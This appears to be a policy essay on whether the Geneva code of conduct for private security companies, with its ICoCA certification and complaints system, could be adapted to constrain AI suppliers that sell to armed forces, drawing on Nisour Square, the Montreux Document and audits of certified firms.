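# Can a Voluntary Industry Code with Certification Constrain AI Firms That Sell to Militaries?

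## The private security code, the AI suppliers and the question

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules for companies that guard people, places or goods, often with weapons and often in conflict zones. It covers when guards may use force, how they must treat people they detain, and how companies vet and train staff and handle complaints. Fifty-eight companies signed it in Geneva in November 2010. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA, or the Association), a Geneva body of governments, companies and civil society groups, has been responsible since 2013 for certifying companies, monitoring them and hearing complaints against them.

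Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now sell to armed forces. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that there is no global agreement on military uses of AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. Could a code with certification, modelled on the Geneva code for private security companies, constrain AI companies? The security industry provides more than a decade of evidence on how such a system performs.

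### How the Code came about

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought private guards into conflict zones in unprecedented numbers. *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* cites reports that contractors outnumbered American personnel on the ground by late 2008. Its author, Buzatu, led the drafting support at DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the oversight of armed forces, and concedes that this may compromise the account's impartiality. Critics at the time said that the guards worked in a "legal vacuum", and one event in Baghdad came to symbolise this complaint.

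Shortly before noon on 16 September 2007, a car bomb went off near where guards from Blackwater, an American firm, were escorting a US official. A second Blackwater team, nineteen men in four heavily armed trucks, drove to the edge of the Green Zone, the fortified government district. There the shift leader disregarded an order from Blackwater's command and took the convoy out to block Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle. Seven of the men opened fire. They killed 14 unarmed civilians, including boys of 9 and 11, according to evidence the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, set out in *Four Former Blackwater Employees Found Guilty Of Charges*. The guards said they were answering gunfire, but eyewitnesses and American investigators said nobody had provoked them.

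EBSCO's *Nisoor Square shooting (Baghdad)* records that the guards had immunity under Iraqi law, but they could be tried in American courts. The first case was dismissed amid claims that State Department investigators had tainted the evidence, and the government revived it on appeal. In 2014 a Washington jury convicted one guard of murder and three of voluntary manslaughter. Thirty witnesses travelled from Iraq for the trial, the largest such group ever to come to the United States for a criminal case. The prosecutors' announcement, *Former Blackwater Employee Found Guilty of Murder in Fatal 2007 Shooting*, reports that a later jury convicted the first man of murder again. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. The first verdicts took seven years, even though the date and the shooters were known, dozens of witnesses testified and the FBI investigated.

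Switzerland had started on the problem before the shooting. According to *Private military and security companies* (2026), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), the government ordered an initiative in December 2005 and worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross from early 2006. Four meetings of governments produced the Montreux Document in September 2008. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* lists the 17 states that finalised it, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan.

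The Montreux Document is addressed to states, which it groups by their relation to a company: the state that hires the company, the state where it operates, and the state where it is registered or headquartered. It restates each group's duties under existing international law and adds 73 good practices on matters such as licensing and supervision, but it creates no new obligations. According to the FDFA's *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it.

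The Montreux Document is addressed to states and depends on them, but security companies often work where the state has little control. Industry representatives made this point at the last Montreux meeting and asked Switzerland for regulation "with teeth" that applied to companies directly. Most companies had worked without incident and objected to being lumped together with Blackwater by the public. They also wanted one clear international standard. Trade associations had already written codes for their members, but Buzatu judges that those codes failed because they could not be effectively enforced.

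Drafting of the private security code began in 2009 with separate workshops for industry, for civil society and academics, and for governments. Eight more workshops and two public drafts followed before the first companies signed in November 2010. States and human rights groups had shaped the text but took on no commitments under it, and few attended the signing ceremony. More than seven hundred companies had signed within three years.

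The oversight body was harder to set up. The Code committed its signatories to do so within 18 months, but it took almost three years. A steering committee with three members each from companies, governments and civil society negotiated the statutes. The parties agreed on them in February 2013, and the Association began work that September. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser (2016), in *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct*, describe a twelve-member board with equal numbers from the three groups. The Association certifies that a company's internal systems and policies meet the Code, monitors whether the company complies, and handles complaints about violations.

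### Who the AI suppliers are

Here, an AI supplier is a company that develops AI models or AI-based systems and sells them, or access to them, to armed forces. The best-known suppliers sell general-purpose models, which can write, summarise, analyse and program for soldiers as they can for anyone else. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

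In May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes.) Some of these companies make models, while others mainly provide the chips or cloud services (rented computing power) that models run on. Anthropic is not on the list because of a dispute over its limits on military use.

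Targeting and intelligence software is a separate market. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges data streams for commanders and helps them choose and strike targets faster. Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the system grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and that the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. The contract ceiling is above $1 billion. Ukraine used another Palantir product to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson, as Mishra and colleagues recount. The US Army has also bought hardware, ordering eight TITAN units, which are mobile stations for targeting intelligence, from Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril for $192 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's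 TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026).

Another category is autonomous systems, which carry out part of a mission without a human at the controls. They include drone swarms, uncrewed boats, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

The contracts suggest that these AI suppliers still have conduct to regulate after they hand over their software, which makes them more like contractors on the job than shops. Biddle writes that the contracts show the military expects the companies themselves to influence how it uses their technology.

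### Code, law, contract, policy

A voluntary code is a set of written rules that no law obliges a company to accept. Rosemann (2008), in *Code of Conduct*, a study that prepared the ground for the private security code, says that once a company has accepted such rules, a binding procedure should govern how others monitor it.

One rule illustrates how the Code differs from a law, a contract or a company policy. The Code lets guards use firearms against people only in self-defence, in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. If a parliament enacted that rule, it would bind every company within the law's reach, whether or not the company agreed to it, and a prosecutor could charge anyone who broke it. If a client wrote the rule into a contract, the client could end the contract over a breach,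 but a bystander who was shot would usually have no claim under a contract between two other parties. If a company adopted the rule as its own policy, its management could repeal it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models and have since lifted the ban, as Mishra and colleagues note.

A code falls between these. An outside body owns the text, so no single company can rewrite it, but any company can leave. ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), the current text, states that it creates no legal obligations beyond those that already exist. But it asks companies to follow it even when a client's contract leaves it out, and not to knowingly sign any contract whose performance would directly and materially conflict with it. On paper, then, following the Code can mean turning down a sale.

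A voluntary code can become binding if a buyer makes it a term of its contracts or a state requires companies by law to join. The contract or statute then gives the code legal force, and companies can choose only whether to do business with that buyer or in that state.

In an audit, an outside examiner gathers evidence, at headquarters and ideally in the field, on whether a company meets a written standard. Certification is the formal statement that it does. Under the Code, a certificate means that a company's systems and policies meet the Code's principles and that the company is undergoing monitoring and audits. The certificate covers how the company is organised, so a certified company could still employ a shift leader who ignores orders.

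Finally, a code constrains a company if it makes the company do something costly, or forgo a sale, when it would not otherwise have done so. This test is demanding because a company can comply fully without being constrained. A company that already trains its guards well can sign the code and pass its audit without changing anything. The same is true of an AI supplier that promises never to build what it had no plan to build. Since nobody can observe what a company would have done without the code, the evidence has to be indirect: procedures that companies changed after joining, contracts they turned down, and members that left when the rules began to restrict them.

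### The argument in five premises

A code constrains a firm only if all of the following hold:

1. Its rules cover the conduct that matters.
2. Someone can detect a breach.
3. Those harmed can bring a complaint.
4. A breach or an exit costs the firm something.
5. The buyer wants the firm to keep the rules.

Most of this was discussed while the Code was being developed. Industry participants at the first workshop wanted it to cover activities highly likely to affect human rights and to hold subcontractors to the same standard. The second and fifth premises follow from Buzatu's objection to leaving the matter to the market, which is that bad companies lose business only if future clients learn how they behaved and clients agree on what counts as bad. Civil society groups asked for an international body that would at least take complaints from people affected by a company's conduct. The fourth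 premise is Rosemann's condition, stated in terms of profit. A code succeeds only where the benefits of accepting limits outweigh what a company could earn by ignoring them.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, on the grounds that good enough inspectors would make complaints unnecessary. A complaints channel still merits separate examination because it helps detect misconduct and gives people who have no contract with the firm their only standing to complain. The people in Nisour Square knew what had happened before any auditor could have, and they had no contract with Blackwater through which to report it.

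The fifth premise matters most because the fourth depends on it. Much of what a company can lose by breaking a code is future business, which buyers control. Industry participants recognised this in 2009, when they singled out government procurement as a means of enforcement, since a state could bar non-compliant companies from bidding. An indifferent buyer weakens a code but leaves it other supports, such as reputation, staff, investors and other customers. A buyer who objects to the rules is worse, because a company then loses sales by keeping the code and wins them by breaking it, which reverses the fourth premise.

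A code that fails any of these five conditions cannot constrain firms, though it might still be useful in other ways, such as giving courts a clear statement of good practice. Meeting all five would not guarantee success, since a penalty may still be too small or a rule too vague.

The case for trying a voluntary code rests on speed and reach. The Code went from first workshop to signature in under two years. A UN draft convention on the same companies appeared in 2008, met steady opposition from Western states and stalled, and a newer UN working group was holding its fifth formal meeting on an international framework in April 2025, according to the FDFA. A code also applies to a company wherever it operates or is based. A security company may be registered in one country, recruit from a second and work in a third, and it can move its headquarters to wherever the rules are laxest.

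However, civil society participants worried in 2009 that, without state power behind it, the Code might merely validate "good" companies and leave the rest unchanged. There was a precedent in the UN Global Compact, a set of ten principles for business that had more than 12,000 participants by 2015 but no oversight of them. Complaints about its members led to no action, and critics called the result "bluewashing", after the UN's colour. Some also accused companies of using the Compact to discourage states from passing binding rules, which would make a weak code worse than none.

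The argument from speed is also weaker than it looks. Companies could agree on the Code quickly in part because it created no new legal liabilities, whereas states take longer to negotiate a treaty because it would bind them. A quick agreement is an advantage only if it then constrains the companies to some extent.

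## Which conduct and which companies the rules cover

Most of the Code's seventy paragraphs concern what a company must require of its own people. The phrase "will, and will require their Personnel to" recurs throughout the text, which ICoCA amended in December 2021. This focus suits a company that supplies guards much better than one that supplies AI, though a few paragraphs are broad enough to cover an AI supplier.

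### What a security company takes on

The central rules govern the use of force. Companies must require their guards to take all reasonable steps to avoid using force, and any force they use must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. The limits on firearms apply in addition to these rules. Each company also writes its own rules for the use of force and agrees them with the client. If a state has authorised guards to help enforce the law, they must meet the standards that apply to its regular police.

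Guards may hold or question detainees only if a state has contracted the company for that work and the guards are trained in the relevant law. Otherwise they may seize a person only to stop imminent violence, or after an attack or crime against the company's people, its clients or property it protects. They must then hand the person over to the authorities as soon as possible.

Companies may not employ anyone under 18 on security work. Before they give someone a weapon, they must check for relevant criminal convictions, a dishonourable discharge, and dismissals from earlier jobs for breaking the Code's principles. Applicants must give access to their past employment records, including those held by armies and police forces. Guards must train repeatedly, including in human rights law and humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Anyone who carries a weapon must be trained on that type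 and model. Companies must hold subcontractors who do security work to the same principles.

A company must hold an inquiry and write a report when a guard fires a weapon outside training, and after injuries, escalations of force and traffic accidents. The report records when and where the incident happened, who was involved, what led up to it and what the company did about it. The company must give a copy to the client and, where the law requires it, to the authorities. Companies must also run a grievance procedure that outsiders can use, publish how to use it, investigate complaints promptly and protect people who report wrongdoing in good faith.

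For armed guards, the Code's rules cover the conduct that matters. The Code would have forbidden the shooting at Nisour Square, required Blackwater to investigate it, and given the victims' families a procedure for complaining to the company.

A few of the Code's duties apply to the company's business rather than to its guards, and these are the ones that could matter for AI. One is paragraph 20, which bars a company from knowingly signing contracts that conflict with the Code or the law. This restricts the company when a contract spells out the objectionable work. If a private client asked a security company to interrogate prisoners, for example, the company would have to decline. The rule restricts less as contracts get vaguer, and a contract that specifies no use is hard to fault. The War Department's classified-network agreements are for "lawful operational use", and a supplier could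 sign such a contract without knowing of any use that would conflict with the Code.

Paragraph 25 is wider because it covers what clients do, and it covers products as well as people. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to stop clients and others from using their products or services to violate human rights or humanitarian law, and to ensure that what they sell does not itself derive from violations. This is also the vaguest duty in the Code, which does not define "reasonable steps".

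### Two definitions

Which conduct and companies the Code covers depends almost entirely on the term "security services", because its principles apply to companies while they perform such services and where there is a risk of abuses or harm to civilians. Most of the services listed in the definition are typical security work: guarding people and convoys, transporting prisoners, searching premises, managing crowds, and working with guard dogs. But the list also includes "operating and maintaining weapons systems" and operational and logistical support for armed or security forces, which includes training and advice, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

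The list is open-ended, since the services "include but are not limited to" the ones named, but it doesn't mention anyone who makes or sells equipment, writes software, stores data or rents out computers. It also omits cybersecurity. According to ICoCA's 2025 research report *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age*, the Association's General Assembly considered adding cybersecurity in 2021 and left it for further consultation. A UN working group's 2011 draft convention had already used broader wording, counting any transfer of knowledge "with security and policing applications" as a security service, which would cover a good deal of military software.

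The Code defines "complex environments" as areas in or recovering from unrest or instability, where the rule of law has broken down substantially and the state can barely cope, if at all. Baghdad in 2007 fits this definition. A developer's office, a data centre in a peaceful country and the headquarters of a well-run army do not, and AI suppliers do most of their work in such places. This is not a serious gap, because the Code treats complex environments as only one of the settings where it applies. The test is the risk of harm, which a company can create from far away. The obstacle to applying the Code to AI suppliers is therefore its definition of security services.

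### Whether the Code already reaches AI suppliers

The Code covers some technology companies that sell to militaries, at least on paper. It defines a private security company as any company whose business includes security services, "irrespective of how such Company describes itself". ICoCA concludes from this that technology companies providing intelligence, surveillance or cybersecurity are private security companies under the Code. Its examples include Palantir, as well as SpaceX and Microsoft, which supplied Ukraine's armed forces with intelligence or communications technology.

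The reading is sound for intelligence and surveillance, because both are on the list, but weaker for cybersecurity. In a shorter policy brief under the same title, ICoCA argues that because the Code obliges companies to obey humanitarian law, it covers the services that humanitarian law governs. But that duty applies to companies the Code already covers, so it doesn't make every activity that humanitarian law governs, such as running a field hospital, a security service.

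The Code applies most easily to companies whose own staff run the equipment. According to the research report, states hire private companies to operate drones, some of them lethal. Such a company is operating a weapons system, and the general rules on force apply to its staff. The Code is dated even here, because its strictest rule concerns "firearms" and an armed drone usually carries other weapons.

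However, the Code binds companies that fit the definition only if they join the Association. The Association counted 189 security companies as members in April 2026, far fewer than had once signed the Code. The research report lists Palantir, SpaceX and Microsoft as non-members. Bernard (2025), a policy adviser at the Association, wrote in March of that year that it "does not reach out to tech companies" and had not yet developed the capacity to engage with them.

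The research report leaves open whether rules for private security should cover companies that produce security technology or only those that use it in operations. Most AI suppliers are producers, so the Code would have little to do with them if the rules covered only companies that use the technology.

### Lubin's proposal

*Symposium on PMSCs*, a July 2025 post on private military and security contractors by Lubin, who teaches law at Indiana University, makes the most developed argument for extending the Code. Lubin thinks the Code is still designed around armed men on site. His counterexample is Anduril, which makes surveillance towers, drones and underwater systems, along with Lattice, software that combines their sensor data to detect threats and help respond to them. Some of this may count as operational support under the existing list, but much of it is hard to classify because the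 same products are sold to commercial, police and military customers.

He would begin by redefining security services by their effects rather than their form. The definition would then cover cloud platforms, satellite operators, data centres and encryption firms, because modern surveillance and targeting depend on what they provide. He suggests starting from the US State Department's 2020 guidance for companies selling products or services with surveillance capabilities.

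Defining coverage by effects would fix the mismatch that the list creates, but the definition has to specify how direct or foreseeable an effect must be. Otherwise it could cover even electricity suppliers, since electricity also affects targeting. The line is hard to draw for a general-purpose model because the developer sells the same product to hospitals and artillery units. Because the code is voluntary, a broader definition increases the number of companies that could join without requiring any of them to do so, and it may deter some that would have accepted narrower duties.

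Lubin also wants the Code to impose duties at the design stage, covering how companies conceive, develop and train their systems. Paragraph 25 is about use, and he objects that it assumes a direct link between a deployed product and a breach of the law. In software, many of the important decisions come earlier. Developers make thousands of design choices, which build in legal interpretations and value judgements that determine how a tool behaves on the battlefield and whether anyone can audit it afterwards.

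He finds support for this in paragraph 25, which also bars goods and services that derive from violations and so could already apply to a model trained on unlawfully gathered data. The remedy might then be "disgorgement", meaning that the company has to give up the model along with the data. That is a creative reading of half a sentence, and the Association cannot compel a company to hand over evidence of what it trained on. But the underlying point is strong, because the developer controls the design, whoever ends up using the product.

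The last step is to clarify the law that the Code relies on. Paragraph 25 assumes that people know what counts as a violation, but for digital operations they often don't. Lubin notes that the treaties on armed conflict barely cover privacy or data protection, and that lawyers struggle to apply terms such as "attack" to services delivered over a network. Human rights law protects privacy, but it lets governments make exceptions for national security and emergencies. Lubin wants both the law and the Code to specify which digital rights still apply in wartime, and what duties private companies have to the people who hold them.

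He reads the Code more accurately on this point than its own custodian. The research report describes paragraph 23 as forbidding companies to depart from the Code under any pressure, including war and threats to national security. But the paragraph rules out those excuses only for the crimes named in paragraph 22, such as war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance. A company that helped an army with mass surveillance and cited national security as its justification might not violate paragraph 23.

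A code probably could not supply the missing clarity. States have not agreed on what humanitarian law requires of data and algorithms, and an association in which governments hold a third of the board seats is unlikely to settle the question for them. Companies can still promise to follow a stricter rule than the law requires, as they did with firearms.

Lubin ends by asking whether states should outsource some security work at all. The Code assumes that they will and tries to limit the damage. A UN draft from March 2025 would prohibit states from contracting out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier drafts had also reserved intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge for the state. Companies now do a growing share of that work through software. If the earlier drafts were right, a code for AI suppliers would regulate some activities that should not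 be for sale, and a certificate might make them seem respectable.

### What the Association has recommended and done

The Association agrees with much of this diagnosis. Its research report recommends that the Association talk to technology producers, their clients and the civil society groups that watch them, create a way for technology companies to join, and build the capacity to monitor those that do. The report also recommends a project to revise the Code.

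Twenty experts discussed how to do this at a workshop in Geneva in March 2025. They thought people could interpret the Code in the light of new technology without changing its wording. If the Association did revise it, they advised against listing individual technologies. They preferred a general requirement that companies check that any new weapon, method or security technology complies with the Code and the law before deploying it. They also wanted more emphasis on privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, and a definition of security services that mentions digital technologies, data protection and cybersecurity. The workshop report, ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance*, favours moving the discussion from sanctions to incentives. That may help with recruitment, but incentives do little to restrain a company that earns more by ignoring the rules.

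The duty to check technology before deploying it comes close to Lubin's design stage, although it would fall on whoever deploys the technology. This makes sense for a guarding firm that buys cameras, but the duty would not cover the developer of a model that an army deploys.

So far the Association has produced material mostly for guarding firms. In November 2024 it and ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank, released a twelve-part toolkit on subjects such as data storage, surveillance and algorithmic bias. ICoCA's *Q4 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that participants saw the toolkit partly as a way to expand membership. The focus on guarding firms' use of technology is understandable, since by 2024 every company in the Association advertised at least one service based on information technology, up from 68.5 percent two years earlier. But that count includes vehicle-tracking apps and remotely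 monitored cameras, which are very different from targeting software.

The revision has not followed. ICoCA's *Q3* (2026), the minutes of a board meeting in October 2025, set out three amendments to the Code, none of them about technology. One would extend the ban on discrimination beyond hiring, another would update the term for rules on force, and the last would let companies publicise their grievance procedures by means other than a website. The board sent the amendments to the members for a vote in December 2025. In November, the secretariat described them as "non-substantive", according to ICoCA's *Q4* (2026).

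ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists integrating technology standards into the Code among five goals for the period to 2030. Yet the agenda for the board's meeting of 20 April 2026, in ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), had no item on this. The board could not have adopted a revision that day anyway, because too few industry directors attended. More than a year after the workshop, there is still no draft. That may not be slow by the standards of international bodies, but it is slow compared with the development of the products the Code would have to cover.

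### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer licenses a general-purpose model to a defence contractor, which builds it into software that proposes targets to an army. The contractor is easier to classify than the developer. It provides intelligence support, which is on the list, if its staff run the software or interpret the results for officers. If it only delivers the software, whether the rules cover it is arguable.

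The Code reaches the developer less directly. A member company must extend the Code to its subcontractors, but only to those that carry out security services under the contract, and supplying a component is not clearly a security service. So the contractor could join the Association and still have no duty to bind the developer. Subcontracting is a weak spot even among guarding firms. In April 2026 the secretariat named oversight of certified companies' smaller subcontractors as a priority.

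The Code might cover the developer for another reason, for example if its engineers also advise soldiers directly. Paragraph 25 would then give the developer some duty to look into what its customers do with its model. It could ask the contractor what the product is for, write limits into the licence, or decline the sale. It could not easily find out what happened afterwards, because it has no contract with the army and the army has reasons to keep targeting secret.

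It is harder to say whether the Code covers a cloud host that sells an army only computing power. This service could count as "logistical support for armed forces", but then the Code would also cover the companies that deliver the army's food and fuel. Lubin's definition, which is based on effects, would include the host. The reasonable steps expected of it would be modest, because a host may not be able to see what its customers run. But it knows who they are and how much capacity they use, and it could cut off a customer after credible reports of abuse.

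Non-voting observer status in the Association is a lighter commitment than membership and might attract such a company. The Association grants it to clients, to firms that provide services to security companies and to others who support the Code's principles. Observers submit a statement of support, but as of April 2026 no terms of reference set out what they must do. A cloud host could therefore attach its name to the Code without accepting a member's duties, unless the board tightens the criteria, which it has begun to discuss.

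When a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. If an army does so, almost nothing in the Code applies. The Code defines a client as an entity that hires, has hired or intends to hire a security company, and this army has hired nobody. The developer has no contract to refuse under paragraph 20 and no staff on the scene to train or discipline. If it does no other military work, it isn't a security company under the Code.

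Paragraph 25 could apply only if the published weights count as goods that the developer provides. All the reasonable steps open to the developer would then come before publication: testing what the model can do, choosing the training data, writing licence terms, or deciding not to publish. A licence term gives little protection against an army that never identifies itself. Lubin's design-stage duties are the only part of any proposal here that would apply to this developer, and they would apply only once, before the weights are published.

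### Who controls the conduct

A company that employs a guard at a checkpoint chose, trained, armed and posted him, and it can call him on the radio or dismiss him. The Code relies on this control when it obliges a company to require something of its personnel. A developer has no such control over a soldier who uses its model. The soldier answers to an army, and the developer may have made its own decisions months earlier and may never learn that he used the model.

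The contrast is only partial. An employer's control has limits too, since Blackwater's shift leader ignored orders from his own command. And a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps a good deal of control, because it can record requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. It loses much of this control when the model moves onto a customer's classified network, and nearly all of it when it publishes the weights. Two suppliers with identical models could therefore differ greatly in their ability to keep the same promise.

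Developers also have an advantage over security companies, because they can train a model once and sell copies of it to everyone, while a security company has to train every guard and hope that each one follows the training under fire. This is the best argument for rules at the design stage. The weakness of such rules is that a design choice affects good and bad uses alike. The ability to sort through thousands of reports and pick out a name helps both an aid agency looking for missing people and an officer drawing up a list of targets, and a developer can't remove it for one without removing it for the other.

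So the first premise holds only in part for AI suppliers. Rules of this type can govern what a supplier builds, whom it sells to and what its own staff do, but they can govern the use of a model in combat only as far as the supplier can see and stop that use.

The Code would have to change a lot to cover AI suppliers, as its duty to report incidents shows. A security company investigates a shooting because its guard was there, and it sends the client a copy of the report. When an AI model runs on a classified network, only the client has the facts. The army would therefore have to report to the company, but the Code places no duties on clients.

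## What a certificate shows

A code can't constrain anyone unless somebody can detect a breach. For security companies, the routine check is certification. The Association does some monitoring of its own, but it bases its certificates largely on audits by private firms, and the audited companies pay those firms.

### From accreditation to audit

The chain starts with a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS approves the certification bodies that audit security companies, following a procedure set out in its *Certifying the Management Systems of Private Security Companies* (2019). UKAS assessors read a certification body's documents, visit its offices and watch it carry out at least one audit. They return every year to watch at least one more security company audit, and they reassess the certification body every fourth year. A certification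 body with twenty security clients could meet this requirement with UKAS watching one audit in twenty.

For work on land, the certification body audits the security company against either PSC.1, an American national standard from March 2012, or ISO 18788, an international standard from 2015. Both are management-system standards, which specify the policies and procedures a company must have but not the results it must reach. PSC.1 follows a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle (ASIS International, *Management System for Quality of Private Security Company Operations*, 2012). For the use of force, this means the company writes rules for its guards, trains them in those rules, reviews its incident reports, and changes the rules or the training when the reports reveal a problem. An auditor asks to see the rules, the training records, the reports and some sign that the company acted on them, but doesn't decide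 whether a particular guard was right to fire.

ASIS International, a professional society for security managers, published PSC.1 but does not enforce it, certify anyone or inspect anyone. It leaves responsibility for any certificate to the issuer. The committee behind the standard included officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the British defence ministry, and staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights First, as well as employees of security companies.

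Before an audit, the company and the certification body agree by contract which services, places and sites it will cover. The auditors should visit every site that contributes to the service, but they may visit a sample if the sites have similar risks, management and operations. When choosing the sample, they should consider the danger to themselves, the company, its client and the local community. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives auditors an excuse to avoid the places where guards are most likely to shoot.

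Surveillance audits normally follow at least once a year, and recertification after three years. If someone makes serious allegations against the company, the certification body may carry out a special audit, but the UKAS guidance does not require one.

Many auditors work under looser supervision than this. ICoCA accepts nineteen certification bodies, but only seven of them are accredited for a security standard. The other twelve hold a general accreditation for certification bodies and have passed ICoCA's competency checks, which include interviews with their auditors. A national accreditation body checks that these twelve are competent and impartial, but not how they apply the security standard. ICoCA accepts them because only four national accreditation bodies run a scheme for ISO 18788. A certification body has a year to get the fuller accreditation once its national accreditation body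 starts such a scheme.

### What the Association takes on trust

A company that holds a certificate for a recognised standard can also apply for certification by the Association. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* require the Association's certification to be "complementary to, and not duplicative of" the outside one. So the Association identifies what the Code requires and the standard omits, and asks the company for evidence on those points only.

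According to an LSE blog post (2014), an outside expert was still comparing the two texts that year to see whether PSC.1 would be enough by itself. It fell slightly short. ICoCA's *General Assembly of Intl. Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers'* (2015) records that members approved the present arrangement in July 2015 with no dissenting votes.

The order of events explains much of the resistance to duplication. The British government endorsed PSC.1 in December 2012, nine months before the Association began work. By the time the Association had a procedure, companies were already buying audits against the standard. With a second full audit, they would have paid twice to have the same things checked, and requiring one would have implied that a government-backed standard was not good enough.

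MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019), who both observed the Code and the standards being developed, also give a less flattering reason in *Certifying Private Security Companies*. In their account, security companies were comfortable with certification because they knew it from quality management and because a private contract with an auditor is easier for them to control. State clients encouraged the approach. The Association's stakeholders then explicitly discouraged it from examining whether certified companies met the standard.

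There is a fair case for this division of labour. If the Association repeated every audit, it would need its own auditors in every conflict zone, and some companies would stay out rather than pay for both. But the Association checks only what the standard does not cover. The standard covers vetting, so if an auditor wrongly concludes that a company vets its guards properly, the Association's check will not find the mistake.

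The Association has sometimes promised clients more than this process can support. Under its Articles, certification concerns a company's "systems and policies". An earlier version of ICoCA's *Certification*, a page for companies and their clients, offered assurance that a company's "procedures and practices" complied with the Code. Practices are what guards do, and auditors of a management system see little of that. The page that replaced it drops the phrase but offers clients "maximum assurance" that their provider is operating responsibly. This assurance is more defensible because it is based on the Association's monitoring and complaints procedures as well as the certificate, provided those procedures work.

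### The small print

GardaWorld Federal Services, an American security company, publishes its PSC.1 certificate, which Intertek (2023) issued. The certificate covers the company's work in high-risk environments for one client programme, the US State Department's Worldwide Protective Services. An appendix lists the head office in Arlington, Virginia, and two projects: static guards for the American embassy in Baghdad, and bodyguards and mobile security for the embassy in the Central African Republic. If the same company guarded a mine for a private client, the certificate would not cover that work. Intertek also disclaims liability to anyone except its client, and so to anyone the guards might harm.

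A narrow scope is not improper, and an auditor can probably examine one programme more thoroughly than a whole company. But people say "certified" without stating the scope. Acuity International, another American company, held a PSC.1 certificate for static and mobile security operations worldwide, including armed work. Both companies could truthfully tell a client that they were certified to PSC.1.

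Acuity's certificate from the Association ran from September 2022 to September 2025, but it was valid only while the company's PSC.1 certificate was current, and that one expired in March 2023 (ICoCA, 2022). For the last two and a half years, nobody could tell from the Association's certificate whether the PSC.1 certificate had been renewed. An outsider would have to look the company up in the Association's register or the international database of certificates, and the database leaves out certificates from certification bodies that hold only the general accreditation.

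Clients may not want to examine certificates closely. The Association tells multinational companies that hiring certified guards helps them meet their duty under new European Union law to check their suppliers' human rights records. *Human rights fitness* (2021) describes companies that hope to outsource these checks to auditors and certifiers. Such a company needs a certificate on file, and a narrow one may serve as well as a broad one.

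### What certified companies published

Some of what the Code and the standards require must be public, including a grievance procedure for outsiders. Anyone can check online whether a company meets these requirements, which is an unusually easy way to test the auditors' work.

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt ran this test on all 16 companies that held the Association's certificate at the time. From February to September 2018, they checked the companies' websites against human rights indicators drawn from the Code and the two standards. No company met every indicator, and one met none.

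Grievance procedures were especially poor. Two companies had none that the public could find. Seven offered a way to complain but did not explain who would hear the complaint, how long it would take, what could result or other such details. Five had procedures meant for employees and whistleblowers, although the standards require one for outsiders such as local communities. Some companies accepted complaints only in English, or only in writing to a head office abroad, which would probably make it hard for someone like an Iraqi shopkeeper to complain.

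Some companies had also got worse since earlier checks. Two had taken down their certificates, others had removed human rights policies, and one link to a grievance procedure stayed broken for at least eight months. A couple had made their procedures easier to find. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt take their results as evidence against the usual hope for a code, which is that companies will adopt its language first and its practices later.

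MacLeod and van Amstel (2022), in *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges*, repeated the exercise for the 34 companies certified as of January 2021. They had planned an in-depth study of how the companies dealt with discrimination, harassment and sexual violence, but found too little published material to support it. Eight companies had published no human rights documents, and three more had published some but no human rights policy. Seven had no grievance mechanism. Only 13 mentioned sexual exploitation or gender-based violence, although the Code has a paragraph on the subject and the Association had issued guidance on it. None of the grievance procedures specifically addressed such harms.

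One in eight certified companies had no grievance procedure in the earlier study, and about one in five had none in the later one. The samples are small and the criteria may have differed, so this is weak evidence that compliance declined, but there is no sign that it improved. The problems were most common among the most recently certified companies, which suggests that certification bodies had not become stricter after the first results. MacLeod worked on both studies, so they are not independent, though anyone could have checked the same websites.

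Because they look at missing documents, the studies are better evidence about auditors than about guards. A certified company that publishes no grievance procedure is breaking a rule, however well its guards behave, and that rule is one of the cheapest to follow and easiest to audit. If auditors let that pass, there is little reason to trust them on matters the public can't see, such as whether a company has seriously assessed the risks to people living near its guards.

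MacLeod and van Amstel found that even the better existing policies tended to repeat the Code's wording without explaining how the company would apply it. Even a detailed policy would not show that guards follow it.

A poor website can also make a company look worse than it is. The company might employ a liaison officer whom the neighbours know and trust, and who would help people who don't read English more than any web page would. MacLeod and van Amstel did not review this kind of outreach.

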